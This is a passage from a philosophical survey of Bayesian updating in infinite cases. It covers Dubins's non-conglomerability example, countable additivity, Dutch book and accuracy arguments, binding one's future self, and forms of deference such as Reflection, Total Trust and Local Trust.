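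Stewart and Nielsen describe the choice between the two theories as a trade-off. Kolmogorov's theory preserves conglomerability, but it makes conditional credences depend on the experiment, and its plans may be improper or fail to exist. The rival theory avoids these defects but violates conglomerability in some uncountable partition. For an agent deciding whether to trust its future self, Kolmogorov's theory seems the better choice when the experiment is known and a proper plan exists, because the agent then can't be led to a foregone conclusion.

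An agent can sometimes be certain of what it learns and still have expected later credences that match its present ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a 1977 result of Dubins, which shows that a merely finitely additive extension of a fair coin's probabilities allows this when the agent learns about the coin's tail events. They leave open whether such an extension exists whenever Kolmogorov's plans are improper.

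### Betting on exact readings

Dutch book arguments are another way to compare updating rules. Vann McGee proved in 1994 that Popper's conditional probabilities protect an agent from sure loss when the agent will learn which cell of a finite partition is true, even if some cells have probability zero. His theorem does not cover continuous measurements, which have infinitely many possible results. In 2018 Rescorla proved that, in a wide class of such cases, only Kolmogorov's rule avoids a sure loss.

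With the coin of unknown bias, a bookmaker can exploit an agent who follows a different rule. Suppose the agent plans to adopt credence x² in heads on learning x, instead of x. Its present credence in heads is 1/2, but its expected later credence is the average of x², which is 1/3. The bookmaker sells the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. She also pays the agent 33.3 cents, which it considers a fair price, for a promise to hand over x² dollars once x is known. When x is announced, the agent hands over x² dollars, and the bookmaker buys the ticket back for the same amount. The agent has lost 16.7 cents, whatever x is and however the coin lands.

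An agent that follows Kolmogorov's rule is safe from such schemes. Any bet it accepts later has an expected value of at least zero by its later credences and therefore, by the integral formula, by its present ones. The bets it accepts now also have an expected value of at least zero by its present credences, so all its bets together cannot guarantee a loss. The same holds for every plan that satisfies the integral formula, even one that responds strangely to some single reading.

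Rescorla's 2018 theorems assume that the agent learns only truths. His 2023 paper drops this assumption, since a navigator may misread her instrument and become certain of the wrong distance. A bookmaker who knew the true distance could profit from knowing more than she does, but this would not show a flaw in her rule. Rescorla therefore supposes that the bookmaker becomes certain of the same things as the agent, whether true or false. For proper plans, Kolmogorov's rule is again the only one that protects the agent.

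Protection from sure loss does not give an agent reason to defer to its later credences here. An agent that suspects its instrument is faulty does not satisfy the second clause of Briggs's Qualified Reflection, and should not fully trust its later credences even if it will update by the right rule. Rescorla presents the 2018 results as theorems about betting and does not argue from them that Kolmogorov's rule is epistemically superior. He also assumes countable additivity throughout.

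### From countable to complete additivity

In 2023 Seidenfeld and colleagues argued that the reasons for countable additivity also support complete additivity, which extends the rule to unions of any number of disjoint events. Complete additivity would rule out the pointer's uniform distribution and allow only distributions that put all their probability on countably many outcomes.

Easwaran had defended countable additivity by allowing a bookmaker to combine infinitely many bets, each of which the agent strictly prefers to not betting. Such bets lead to a sure loss in de Finetti's lottery but not for the pointer. Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that the result changes if the bookmaker can also use conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition is false.

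The agent with credence 1/3 given each circle through the poles illustrates their method. The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 49 cents that pays a dollar if the point is in the zone near the equator. For each circle, she also arranges to buy an identical ticket from the agent for 35 cents if the point lies on that circle. The agent regards all these bets as favourable. Only one of the conditional bets takes effect, and the agent loses 14 cents wherever the point is. If the point is a pole, a similar bet on that cell has the same result. Under the assumptions of the 2016 theorem, a bookmaker can do this to any agent whose full conditional probabilities extend a countably additive but not completely additive prior.

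Easwaran's other argument uses what he calls the comparative principle, which rules out a probability function if another gives every cell of some partition a higher probability. De Finetti's lottery violates the principle, because procedure B in Dubins's example gives every number a positive probability. The pointer satisfies it, because no real-valued probability can be positive at every point of the circle. So the principle appears to require only countable additivity.

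Seidenfeld and colleagues show that this depends on which events have probabilities. For some large collections of events, countable additivity implies complete additivity. For others, no probability satisfies the principle in every countable partition. One example is the sentences of propositional logic built from infinitely many basic sentences, treated as an abstract algebra. Stewart and Nielsen add that the principle is equivalent to the law of total probability in a countable partition whose cells all have positive probability. Someone who accepts exceptions to that law therefore has little reason to adopt the principle.

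A defender of countable additivity can avoid losing to the bookmaker in the globe example by using Kolmogorov's theory, as Easwaran prefers. An agent about to learn which circle through the poles contains the point would then have credence 1/2 given each circle, and would refuse to sell the ticket for 35 cents. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that this begs the question, because Kolmogorov's plans are defined only for countably additive credences. Their objection is sound against anyone who uses the theory to argue for countable additivity, but it gives an agent whose credences are already countably additive no reason to distrust what it will believe after reading a known instrument.

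## Whether the prior or the updating rule is at fault (2013 to 2024)

An agent with countably additive credences can trust what it will believe after reading a known instrument, but the credences of the agent in Dubins's example are not countably additive. It gives credence 1/2 to procedure A, de Finetti's infinite lottery, and knows that conditionalising on the announced number will reduce this to 0, whatever the number is. It therefore cannot keep its prior, conditionalise and also trust its future self. Philosophers have argued for giving up each of these three.

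### Expected accuracy

One way to judge an updating rule is to ask how accurate the agent expects the rule to make it. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a credence by squaring its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false. If A has probability p, the expected score of a credence q in A is

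p(1 − q)^2 + (1 − p)q^2.

This is lowest when q = p, so an agent expects its own credence to be more accurate than any other. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used scores with this property to defend conditionalising when there are finitely many things to learn. They showed that no other updating plan has a better expected score by the agent's present credences. Easwaran's *Expected Accuracy Supports Conditionalization—and Conglomerability and Reflection* (2013) extends the argument to infinite cases and also defends conglomerability and Reflection. Huttegger similarly derives general versions of Reflection, with exceptions of probability zero when the space of possibilities is infinite.

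A short calculation connects accuracy with Reflection. Suppose the agent's present credence in A is p, and its plan gives an expected later credence of m. If it raised every planned credence by a small amount d, its expected score would change by

d^2 − 2d(p − m).

If m is below p, a small enough increase improves the score, so the plan was not the best available. If the increase would push a credence above 1, the agent can cap it at 1, which improves the score further. If m is above p, a small decrease likewise improves the score. The best plan, if there is one, must therefore satisfy the expectation form of Reflection. If conditionalising is the best plan, the agent's present credence must be the average of its conditional credences, so it lies within their range.

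Countable additivity comes in when one shows that conditionalising is best. Let q(n) be the credence in A that the agent plans to adopt on seeing the number n. The natural proof adds up the contributions of the separate numbers to the expected score:

the sum over n of P(A and n)(1 − q(n))^2 + P(B and n)q(n)^2.

Each term is lowest when q(n) = P(A|n), so no plan can have a lower sum. If the agent's credences are countably additive, this sum is the plan's expected score. In Dubins's example the two differ. P(A and n) is zero for every n, so the sum is zero for an agent that conditionalises. But that agent will have credence 0 in A even if A is operating, which has probability 1/2, so its expected score is 1/2. If it ignored the number and kept its credence of 1/2, it would score 1/4 in every case, so by its own prior it should expect to be more accurate if it ignores the evidence.

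Easwaran's result therefore cannot persuade someone who already rejects countable additivity. Howson notes that accuracy arguments for the ordinary axioms of probability do not seem to yield countable additivity either without a further assumption.

A more direct objection to the prior uses the comparative principle, which de Finetti's lottery violates because every number is more probable under procedure B. In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran defends the principle by imagining that each number belongs to a ticket-holder. Every ticket-holder would prefer procedure B to procedure A, even though each procedure produces exactly one winner. That seems absurd, because improving some people's chances in such a lottery ought to worsen somebody else's.

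A defender of de Finetti's lottery can reply that under A the ticket-holders' individual chances do not add up to the chance that one of them wins. Calling this impossible assumes countable additivity. The example makes the lottery look stranger without showing a contradiction in the agent's prior.

### Howson's case against conditionalising

Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, accepted de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity and concluded that conditionalising cannot be a general rule for agents who reject it. He argued from a version of Reflection restricted to sound methods of updating. The agent knows that conditionalising will give it credence 1 in procedure B. Supposing something one is already certain of changes nothing, so if conditionalising were sound, Reflection would require the agent to have credence 1 in B now.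 Howson thought it absurd to demand this regardless of the information that led the agent to its prior, and concluded that conditionalising is not sound in this case.

In 2018 Howson used similar reasoning against Pruss's infinitesimal version of the example. He argued that an agent with credence 1/2 in A has already considered every number it might see. If the agent keeps this credence while knowing that each number would reduce it to zero, the agent has implicitly rejected conditionalising. Howson denied that the agent should adopt P(A|n) as its new credence on seeing n, but he did not dispute that P(A|n) is zero.

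The argument shows that the prior conflicts with conditionalising, but not which of the two to reject. Someone more confident in conditionalising than in infinite lotteries could use the same steps to reject the prior.

De Finetti's strategy of betting on B up to some cut-off k, and on A above it, gives Howson some independent support. For any k, the overall chance of winning is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 − 2^−k) = 1 − 2^−(k+1).

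Even a cut-off of 1 gives a chance of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for an agent that conditionalises and always bets on B. Howson gave the chance as 1 − 2^−k, which is correct only if B is operating.

Howson also described the updating rule that corresponds to such a strategy. If the agent learns a number up to k, it becomes certain of B. If it learns a larger number, its credence in B becomes 1/(1 + 2^k), which is about 0.001 when k is 10. These are the credences it would have if it had learned only whether the number exceeds k. Its expected later credence in A is 1/2, as Reflection requires, and its expected Brier score is about 0.0005 when k is 10. The agent can thus trust its future self if that self ignores most of what it learns. With k = 10, for example, an agent that sees 11 must respond only to the fact that the number is above 10.

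There is no best cut-off, however. As k grows, the chance of winning approaches 1, but the strategy approaches betting on B whatever the number, which wins only half the time. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* studies this kind of discontinuity, where a series of ever better choices converges on a much worse one.

Howson mentioned another rule, on which the agent's credence in B after seeing n is 2^−n. This is consistent with the idea that smaller numbers favour B more strongly, but it performs poorly. The agent's expected later credence in B is 1/6 instead of 1/2, and its expected Brier score is about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the number.

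Any particular cut-off can also be improved on. If the agent switches its response to 11 from A to B, its chance of winning rises by 2^−12, the prior probability that B will produce 11. Switching the response to any other number above the cut-off also raises the chance of winning. Yet if the agent switches them all, its chance falls back to 1/2. The prior therefore supports departing from conditionalising for infinitely many numbers together, but not for any one of them. This seems a serious weakness in Howson's proposal, because the agent will see only one number.

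### Dutch books on both sides

According to the Dutch book argument for conditionalising, which Rescorla discusses, an agent who follows any other updating rule is open to a sure loss. Howson replied in 2018 that in Dubins's example a bookmaker would need infinitely many bets, so the agent would not be incoherent by de Finetti's definition. But because each number has a positive probability, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit with at most three bets.

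Suppose the agent uses a cut-off of 10, so that on seeing 11 its credence in A will be about 0.999. The prior probability of 11 is 1/4,096. The bookmaker proposes the following trades:

- Before the number appears, the agent gives the bookmaker a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is 11 and A is operating. The agent considers zero a fair price, since it gives this combination probability zero.
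- The agent also buys a ticket that pays 99.9 cents if the number is 11. The fair price is 99.9/4,096, or about 0.024 cents.
- If the number is 11, the agent buys a ticket on A for 99.9 cents.

If 11 appears, the agent's dollar ticket on A cancels the one it gave away, and its winnings on 11 cover the 99.9 cents it spent. If another number appears, only the second ticket matters, and it pays nothing. Either way the agent loses 0.024 cents, or about 244 dollars if the stakes are a million times larger. The bookmaker can pay a tiny sum for the first ticket and still profit, so the scheme works even if the agent won't give that ticket away for nothing.

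A different kind of Dutch book targets the prior. A bookmaker can use a scheme from Easwaran's paper to exploit an agent that is certain A is operating. The agent sells a ticket on 1 for a third of a dollar, a ticket on 2 for a ninth, a ticket on 3 for a twenty-seventh, and so on. Each sale looks favourable to the agent because it gives the ticket no chance of winning. But it receives only 50 cents in all and must pay out a dollar. No such scheme works for the pointer on the circle, because it would require uncountably many positive payments, which have an infinite sum.

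Easwaran allows only schemes in which a finite amount of money changes hands. He cites Vann McGee, who showed in 1999 that without this limit a bookmaker could exploit anyone who gives positive probability to infinitely many possibilities, whether or not their credences are countably additive.

Infinitesimal probabilities do not protect an agent from a sure loss. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God will choose one of infinitely many planets, and that Gabriel gives each the same infinitesimal probability. For each n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that costs him 2 dollars if God chooses planet n and otherwise pays him 1/2^n dollars. Gabriel should welcome each bet, because he is almost certain to gain from it and the gain is not infinitesimal. If he accepts them all, he will lose 2 dollars on one bet and win less than a dollar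 in total on the others.

De Finetti did not count sure losses of this kind as incoherence, because he thought it begged the question to treat infinitely many fair bets as a fair package. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain that he also allowed any option unless another was uniformly better, and that he chose this principle to accommodate merely finitely additive expectations. For example, an agent certain that A is operating gives an expected value of zero to a ticket that pays 1/n dollars if the number is n. The ticket is sure to pay something, but for any fixed positive sum it might pay less, so it is not uniformly better than nothing.

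Arntzenius and colleagues agree with de Finetti about infinite Dutch books but give a different reason. They imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take any of them, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Whatever else she takes, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she can stay. The same is true of every other piece, yet if she takes them all, she must leave. Infinitely many individually good deals can therefore make a bad package even when no probabilities are involved, so there is no reason to expect infinitely many good bets to make a good package.

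This is a better defence than de Finetti's, because it would apply even to people who are indifferent to risk. It does not protect an agent that refuses to conditionalise, since the scheme with the number 11 uses only a few bets. The betting arguments therefore count against Howson's updating rules more clearly than against the prior.

### Howson's change of mind

Howson abandoned his earlier solution in an article that appeared in 2024, after his death. He now thought rejecting conditionalising was "a strategy of despair", because conditionalising is how Bayesians learn from experience, and giving it up would amount to giving up Bayesianism. He rejected the prior instead and no longer defended de Finetti's lottery. He pointed out that for any number, however large, someone who believes in the lottery must be certain that the winning number is larger.

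Howson's new argument starts from the old idea that certainty carries over from premises to whatever follows from them. In first-order logic, anything that follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them, so finite additivity is enough to guarantee that certainty carries over, but it isn't enough for reasoning with infinitely long conjunctions, which are common in probability theory. Howson therefore added what he called the C-minus rule, under which the conjunction of countably many propositions has probability 1 if each of them does.

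The rule excludes the prior in Dubins's example. Since P(A|n) is zero, the agent must give probability 1 to "if the number is n, A is not operating". This holds for every n, so by the C-minus rule the agent must be certain that all these conditionals are true. Some number is sure to appear, so A is certainly not operating, which contradicts the prior of 1/2. The rule excludes the prior in de Finetti's lottery for a similar reason, since each statement "ticket n does not win" has probability 1 but they cannot all be true.

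Howson restricted the rule to countable lists because an uncountable version would exclude every continuous distribution, including the one for the pointer. He defended the restriction by arguing that measurements only ever identify an interval, never an exact point, and that an interval can be divided into at most countably many smaller intervals.

The C-minus rule is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson left open whether to adopt the stronger principle. But his rule is too weak to prevent foregone conclusions. Replace A with a procedure that gives each number n a probability of 2^−n/100. These probabilities add up to only 1/100, which finite additivity allows. If the agent gives this procedure and B a prior of 1/2 each, its credence in the new procedure after seeing any number is

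(1/100) / (1/100 + 1) = 1/101.

The agent knows in advance that its credence will fall from 0.5 to just under 0.01. Yet it obeys the C-minus rule. Every combination of a procedure and a number has positive probability, so only propositions that are true in every case have probability 1. The rule fails to exclude Pruss's infinitesimal version for the same reason. As Stewart and Nielsen note, a real-valued probability is conglomerable in every countable partition only if it is countably additive. Someone who rejects the prior to avoid foregone conclusions therefore needs full countable additivity, including the bias towards some finite set of tickets that de Finetti objected to.

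### Binding one's future self

Arntzenius and colleagues keep both the prior and conditionalising. Even if they accepted countable additivity, it would not satisfy them, because an agent with full conditional probabilities can still face a foregone conclusion in an uncountable partition. Excluding those cases too would require denying that the agent has credences conditional on events of probability zero, and they doubt that anyone could then say how the agent should update on such an event. Kolmogorov's plans partly answer this doubt, at least when the agent knows which experiment it will perform.

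They admit that their view has the strange consequence that Gabriel can give himself almost any credence he likes that God will choose an odd-numbered planet. To reach 1/5, he can sort the planets into groups of five, each with one odd-numbered planet, and ask which group contains the chosen planet. With other groupings, he could reach any other fraction between 0 and 1.

The problem also arises without numerical probabilities. *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability* derives a similar result for judgements of comparative confidence, such as being at least as confident of rain as of snow. It also suggests that the numerical version did not trouble de Finetti because he understood probabilities as betting ratios, and the oddity is less obvious in betting behaviour than in an agent's actual opinions.

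An agent that accepts this view has a practical reason to restrict its future choices. When the agent in Dubins's example must choose between the dollar ticket on A and a sure 40 cents, it would pay up to 10 cents not to see the number first. But if it could commit beforehand to taking the 40 cents when the number is at most 10 and the ticket otherwise, it would expect about 70 cents, the same as if it were going to learn only whether the number exceeds 10. It should then be willing to pay nearly 20 cents to look.

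The agent can also protect itself from the bookmaker who sells it the ticket for 50 cents and buys the ticket back for a cent, if it binds itself to refuse the second trade. Arntzenius and colleagues recommend this in a similar two-bet case.

Eve needs something stronger than an ordinary resolution to make her follow her plan whatever she later prefers. If she only resolves to take the first million pieces of apple and then stop, she will still do better by taking the next piece when she reaches it, provided that this choice doesn't affect her later ones. A person might hand the decision to someone else, and an agent that can modify itself might rewrite the part that chooses.

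The commitment must also be very reliable when there are infinitely many decisions. If Eve had even a one in ten million chance of taking each piece she meant to refuse, independently of the others, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many. The agent in Dubins's example makes only one choice, so it can tolerate a less reliable commitment. A 1 per cent chance of failure would cost it about 0.3 cents.

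Binding does not remove the difficulty of choosing a cut-off. In this example the choice matters little, because a cut-off of k gives an expected value of 70 − 20 × 2^−k cents, which approaches 70 but never reaches it. When the agent's possible gains have no upper limit, it cannot settle for a plan that comes close to the limit. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If every extra year is equally valuable, each lifespan is better than all the shorter ones, but there is no limit to how much better a longer one could be.

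The plan also creates a problem when the agent has to carry it out. If the agent sees the number 11, it will be certain that B is operating and that the ticket is worthless. It would then pay almost 40 cents to be released from its commitment and take the sure payment instead. Its earlier self has arranged for it to ignore a belief that it reached by conditionalising on true evidence. The earlier self is therefore overriding the later one instead of deferring to it, even though the later self knows more and has made no mistake that the earlier self can identify.

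Arntzenius and colleagues accept that, if Eve's present choice does not influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking it, since refusing would not change what the others do. On their view, Eve suffers because she cannot commit herself, and none of her choices is irrational.

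Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to this defence. He argues that excusing a decision rule whenever it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and he suggests that we should reject the excuse. The excuse also applies equally to the agent that does not conditionalise. That agent, with its cut-off of 10, could avoid its sure loss by binding itself not to buy the last ticket if the number is 11.

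## Which forms of deference survive (2013 to 2026)

An agent that binds its future self is no longer deferring to it. But the agent in Dubins's example might still be able to defer in a weaker sense than the interval form of Reflection requires. All the usual forms of Reflection hold for an agent that is certain to conditionalise on one of finitely many pieces of evidence, each with positive probability. When there are infinitely many things the agent might learn, some forms can hold while others fail.

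### Four forms of Reflection

The value, expectation and interval forms all relate the agent's present credence in A to its later credence in A. A fourth version, the function form, concerns its later credences about everything. With P for the agent's present credences, Q for its later ones, and ρ for one complete set of credences that Q might turn out to be, the function form is

P(A | Q = ρ) = ρ(A).

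Supposing that it will have exactly the credences in ρ, the agent now has ρ's credence in A.

*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) qualifies the interval form for infinite cases. The present credence must lie in the range spanned by every set of later values that has probability 1, so the agent can ignore values it is certain not to reach.

The function form implies the other three under some assumptions. The event that Q(A) = r divides into smaller events, one for each ρ that gives A the value r. By the function form, the agent's credence in A is r given each of these events. If its credences are conglomerable, its credence in A is also r given the whole event, which is the value form. The law of total probability then gives the expectation form, and the interval form follows from that. Dubins's agent violates both conglomerability and the law of total probability.

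The value form can apply even if the agent cannot list what it might learn. Huttegger discusses what Skyrms called black-box learning, such as thinking about a topic for a while. The agent can treat its later credence as the evidence, provided it already has credences about what that later credence will be.

### Testing the four forms on Dubins's example

In the original example, each number has probability zero under procedure A. In Pruss's version, each has the same infinitesimal probability ε.

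| Form of Reflection | Zero probabilities | Infinitesimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Function form | holds | holds |
| Value form | fails | holds |
| Expectation form | fails | fails |
| Interval form | fails | fails |

The function form holds because each number the agent might see would lead to different later credences. The agent will be certain of 3 only if it sees 3, so supposing that it will have those credences amounts to supposing that the number is 3. On that supposition, its current credences already match its later ones.

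The agent learns much less from the later credence in A. In the original example, that credence is 0 for every number, so the value form fails there. The agent violates even a very weak special case of the interval form: if the probability of A will be the same whatever the agent learns, it should have that value now. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* identifies this special case with Savage's sure-thing principle.

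The value form holds in Pruss's version because the exact later credence in A does reveal the number. But this depends on how the infinitesimals are distributed. Suppose that procedure A has an infinitesimal chance δ of copying procedure B, and otherwise runs de Finetti's original lottery. Each number n then has the infinitesimal probability δ × 2^−n under A, and for every n,

P(A|n) = δ × 2^−n / (δ × 2^−n + 2^−n) = δ / (1 + δ).

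The agent now knows exactly what its later credence will be, so the value form fails as it did in the original example. The value form's success in Pruss's version is therefore a poor reason for the agent to trust its later self.

The function form is more robust, but it gives the agent little guidance before the number appears. If the agent received a note from its later self that read only "I am almost certain of B", it would learn nothing, because it already knew it would come to think so. If the note also gave the number, the agent would change its mind. The function form requires the agent to accept its later self's full opinion once it knows that opinion, but doesn't require it to let its later self decide.

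### Why no infinite sum rescues the expectation form

The expectation form fails in Pruss's version. Ordinary infinite sums do not suit hyperreal numbers, but a direct derivation from three modest requirements shows that no better way of summing would prevent the failure.

- If every term of one series is at most as large as the corresponding term of another, then so is its sum.
- Multiplying every term by the same number multiplies the sum by that number.
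- The probabilities P(1), P(2), P(3), ... sum to 1, because some number is sure to appear.

The agent's expected later credence in A is the sum of P(n) × P(A|n) over all n. Each P(A|n) is infinitesimal, so each term is less than P(n)/100. The first requirement then implies that the expected later credence is at most the sum of the terms P(n)/100, and the other two imply that this sum is 1/100. The same argument works with any positive real number in place of 1/100. The expected later credence is therefore smaller than every positive real number, while the present credence is 1/2.

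Without any one of the three requirements, the result would hardly be an average. Without the first, the expected credence could be larger than every credence the agent might come to have. Without the second, it could depend on whether credences are written as fractions or percentages. Without the third, the weights would not add up to 1.

The derivation also limits any theory of infinitesimal probability. Since P(n) × P(A|n) equals P(A and n), the probabilities of "A and 1", "A and 2" and so on cannot add up to P(A) under any sum that meets the three requirements. A theory that includes such a sum and requires all probabilities to add up must exclude Pruss's example.

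### Trusting an adviser's decisions

Matching an expected credence may be the wrong test of deference. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to someone means preferring their decisions to your own. More precisely, for any finite set of options, you expect to do at least as well by letting the adviser choose, using your utilities and their credences, as by choosing any one option yourself. They call this principle Value.

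One of their examples has two possibilities, say rain and no rain, and you give each a credence of 0.5. The adviser's credence in rain is 0.9 if it will rain and 0.2 if it will not. The adviser is closer to the truth than you in both cases, so you should gladly let them choose. But you expect their credence in rain to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which violates the expectation form. You also violate the function form, because if you learned that the adviser's credence was 0.9, you could infer that it would rain.

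The adviser could make the same inference if they knew their own credence. Dorst and colleagues call an adviser "modest" if the adviser is uncertain whether their own opinions are the expert ones, and designed their theory to allow deference to modest advisers.

Suppose the adviser's credence in rain is 0.2 if it will rain and 0.8 if it will not. The average is 0.5, as the expectation form requires, but this adviser would choose the losing side of every even bet on rain. Agreement on average is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting an adviser to decide for you.

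Dorst and colleagues' alternative is Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the adviser's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is your own expected value. If you learn that the adviser's estimate is high, yours should be high too, though it need not be the same. The principle also implies the corresponding rule for low estimates.

The principle has to cover quantities as well as propositions. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possibilities in which you would follow the adviser's lead about every proposition, even conditionally on other propositions, but should not let them decide for you. You give the possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The adviser would favour the bet whichever of their possible opinions they held, but by your credences it loses 0.26 on average.

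Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent if there are finitely many possible worlds. To illustrate one half of the proof, suppose that when the adviser's estimate of X is at least 10, yours is only 9. Someone offers a choice between X and a sure payment just below 10. The adviser will take X exactly when their estimate is at least 10, and in those cases you expect only 9, so you would rather take the sure payment yourself. This uses the finiteness assumption, because the payment must be higher than every possible adviser estimate below 10. The other half of the proof also needs the assumption, to guarantee that a certain set of expected gains has a largest member.

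Total Trust and Value both fail in both versions of Dubins's example. Let X be 1 if procedure B is operating and 0 otherwise. The later self's estimate of X will be at least 0.99 whatever the number is. The agent already knows this, so learning it would leave the agent's own estimate at 1/2, and Total Trust fails. Value fails because the later self would always take a sure 40 cents over the dollar ticket on A, which the agent now values at 50 cents. Replacing exact credences with thresholds makes deference to modest advisers possible, but it does not help here, because a single threshold groups together infinitely many numbers.

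Dorst and colleagues also show that, in their finite setting, an agent fails to value its later decisions exactly when a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by offering it one set of options before its credences change and another after, each including the option not to bet. The bookmaker who sells Dubins's agent the ticket on A for 50 cents and buys it back for a cent uses offers of this kind. Value is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure. The accuracy result compares estimates of one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) considers measures that score all of an adviser's estimates together.

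### When there are infinitely many worlds

The equivalence between Total Trust and Value can fail in infinite cases, even if credences are countably additive. Weatherson's *Deference and Infinite Frames* (2026) gives a counterexample in each direction.

In the first, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If the first tails comes on toss x, the later self learns only that there were at least x tosses. The agent totally trusts this later self. Option i pays 2^i dollars if there are more than i tosses, and nothing otherwise. Each option has a 2^−i chance of paying, so in advance it is worth a dollar. If the coin stops on toss x, option x is among the best by the later self's credences, but it pays nothing. A later self that always chose this option would never win, so Value fails.

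This counterexample needs infinitely many options and unbounded payments. It also depends on how the later self breaks ties. After learning that there were at least x tosses, where x > 1, the later self could instead take option x − 1, which has the same expected value and is certain to pay.

Weatherson's second counterexample involves evidence of probability zero. This time the later self learns that there were at most x tosses. If the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, the later self learns nothing. Let Y be 1 − 2^−n if there are n tosses, and 0 if the tosses never end. The prior expected value of Y is 2/3, and ruling out large numbers of tosses always lowers it. The later self's estimate is therefore 2/3 only if the tosses never end, in which case Y is 0. Total Trust fails at the threshold 2/3, but Value holds because a case of probability zero makes no difference to expected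 utility.

One could repair Total Trust here by ignoring thresholds that the later self has no chance of reaching. That repair fails in Dubins's example, because the later self is certain to pass the threshold. The example also works without unlimited payments or tied options.

Infinite cases can also allow forms of deference that finite ones exclude. Suppose two advisers might disagree, and their credences can take only finitely many values. Snow Zhang proved that an agent cannot then satisfy the value form towards both advisers and also plan to adopt a credence strictly between theirs whenever they disagree. Weatherson shows that this is possible with a continuous range of values. In his example, one adviser knows more than the other, but the agent does not know which. In a finite version, some credences would be possible only for the better-informed adviser and would reveal which one that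 was. In the continuous version, the agent can never be sure which adviser knows more and has to weigh both opinions.

### Trust about some questions only

People usually defer to an adviser only on certain subjects. *Deference and Delegation*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, informally presents the theory of Dorst and colleagues. One post, *Local Trust*, by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, applies it to advisers whose expertise is limited. Local trust requires the threshold rule to hold, for both high and low estimates, only for quantities within the relevant subject.

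The post imagines a weather forecaster, Alice, with this record:

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Suppose your credence in rain is 40 per cent before you hear Alice's forecast. If you learn that her credence is at least 75 per cent, yours should rise to exactly 75. At every other threshold too, learning that her credence is at least that high should make yours at least that high. You should therefore let her decide any bet on rain for you. But if you learn that her credence is exactly 75 per cent, yours should be 70, so the value form fails, even though nothing in the example requires Alice to doubt her own expertise. The expectation form also fails, because your expectation of her credence is nearly 42 per cent, while your own credence is 40.

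If you can hear Alice's forecast before betting, you should use your own corrected figure instead of leaving the choice to her. A commenter on the post asked whether this makes you more of an expert on Alice's forecasts than she is. The reply was that it does, with a more extreme example in which Alice's credence in rain is 60 per cent whenever it is going to rain and 40 per cent whenever it is not. You would rather bet on her credences than on your own 50 per cent, but you would do better still by treating her 60 per cent as proof of rain. *Local Trust* relates this to delegation in general, where one party wants to use another's knowledge while keeping some oversight.

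Local trust also shows how much deference is possible in Dubins's example. The agent can trust its later self about the number, which that self will have seen. It can also trust that self about bets on the procedures that are called off if the number exceeds a fixed limit, such as a billion. Only finitely many numbers then matter, and each has positive probability, so the finite proof applies. The agent has reason to overrule its later self only about bets that remain in force for infinitely many numbers.

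### Doubting one's own updating

Dubins's agent refuses free evidence even though it is certain it will conditionalise. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent without this certainty can have good reason to refuse free evidence even when there are only finitely many possibilities.

In Neth's example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can decline to bet or bet on either result of the second toss, winning 1 dollar if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. The first toss gives no information about the second, and by her present credences either bet loses 50 cents on average. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that seeing the first toss will make her commit the gambler's fallacy. She would then become 90 per cent confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and would bet accordingly. Seeing the first toss therefore has an expected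 value of −ε/2 dollars, and she should decline to look. This is so even if she will in fact always conditionalise, because the expected loss arises from her doubt that she will.

If Ann gives any positive probability to failing to conditionalise, there is some choice before which she should refuse free evidence. Suppose that on learning E she would have credence r in A if she conditionalised, but she thinks she might instead reach a higher credence q. Someone can offer her a bet on A that applies only if E is true and is worth taking only at credences above some number between r and q. If she reaches q, she will take the bet, although by her present credences it loses money on average. If q is below r, a similar bet against A has the same effect.

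Neth's theorem assumes that suitable payoffs are available and that, given the evidence, how Ann updates is unrelated to which act is actually best. The second assumption excludes, for instance, a clairvoyant whose departures from conditionalising would improve her choices.

The theorem does not show that small doubts should often stop someone from looking, since the bet is designed to exploit the doubt. In another of Neth's examples, the coin has an unknown bias, and the first toss is useful evidence about the second. If Ann conditionalises after seeing heads, her credence in a second head will be 2/3, and she will take an even one-dollar bet with an expected gain of 33 cents. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90 per cent confident, she will prefer a bet that wins 2 dollars or loses 10. By her present credences, that bet would lose 2 dollars on average. The expected value of looking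 is

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is positive as long as ε is below 1/7. Ann can therefore tolerate a substantial risk of overreacting before she should refuse to look.

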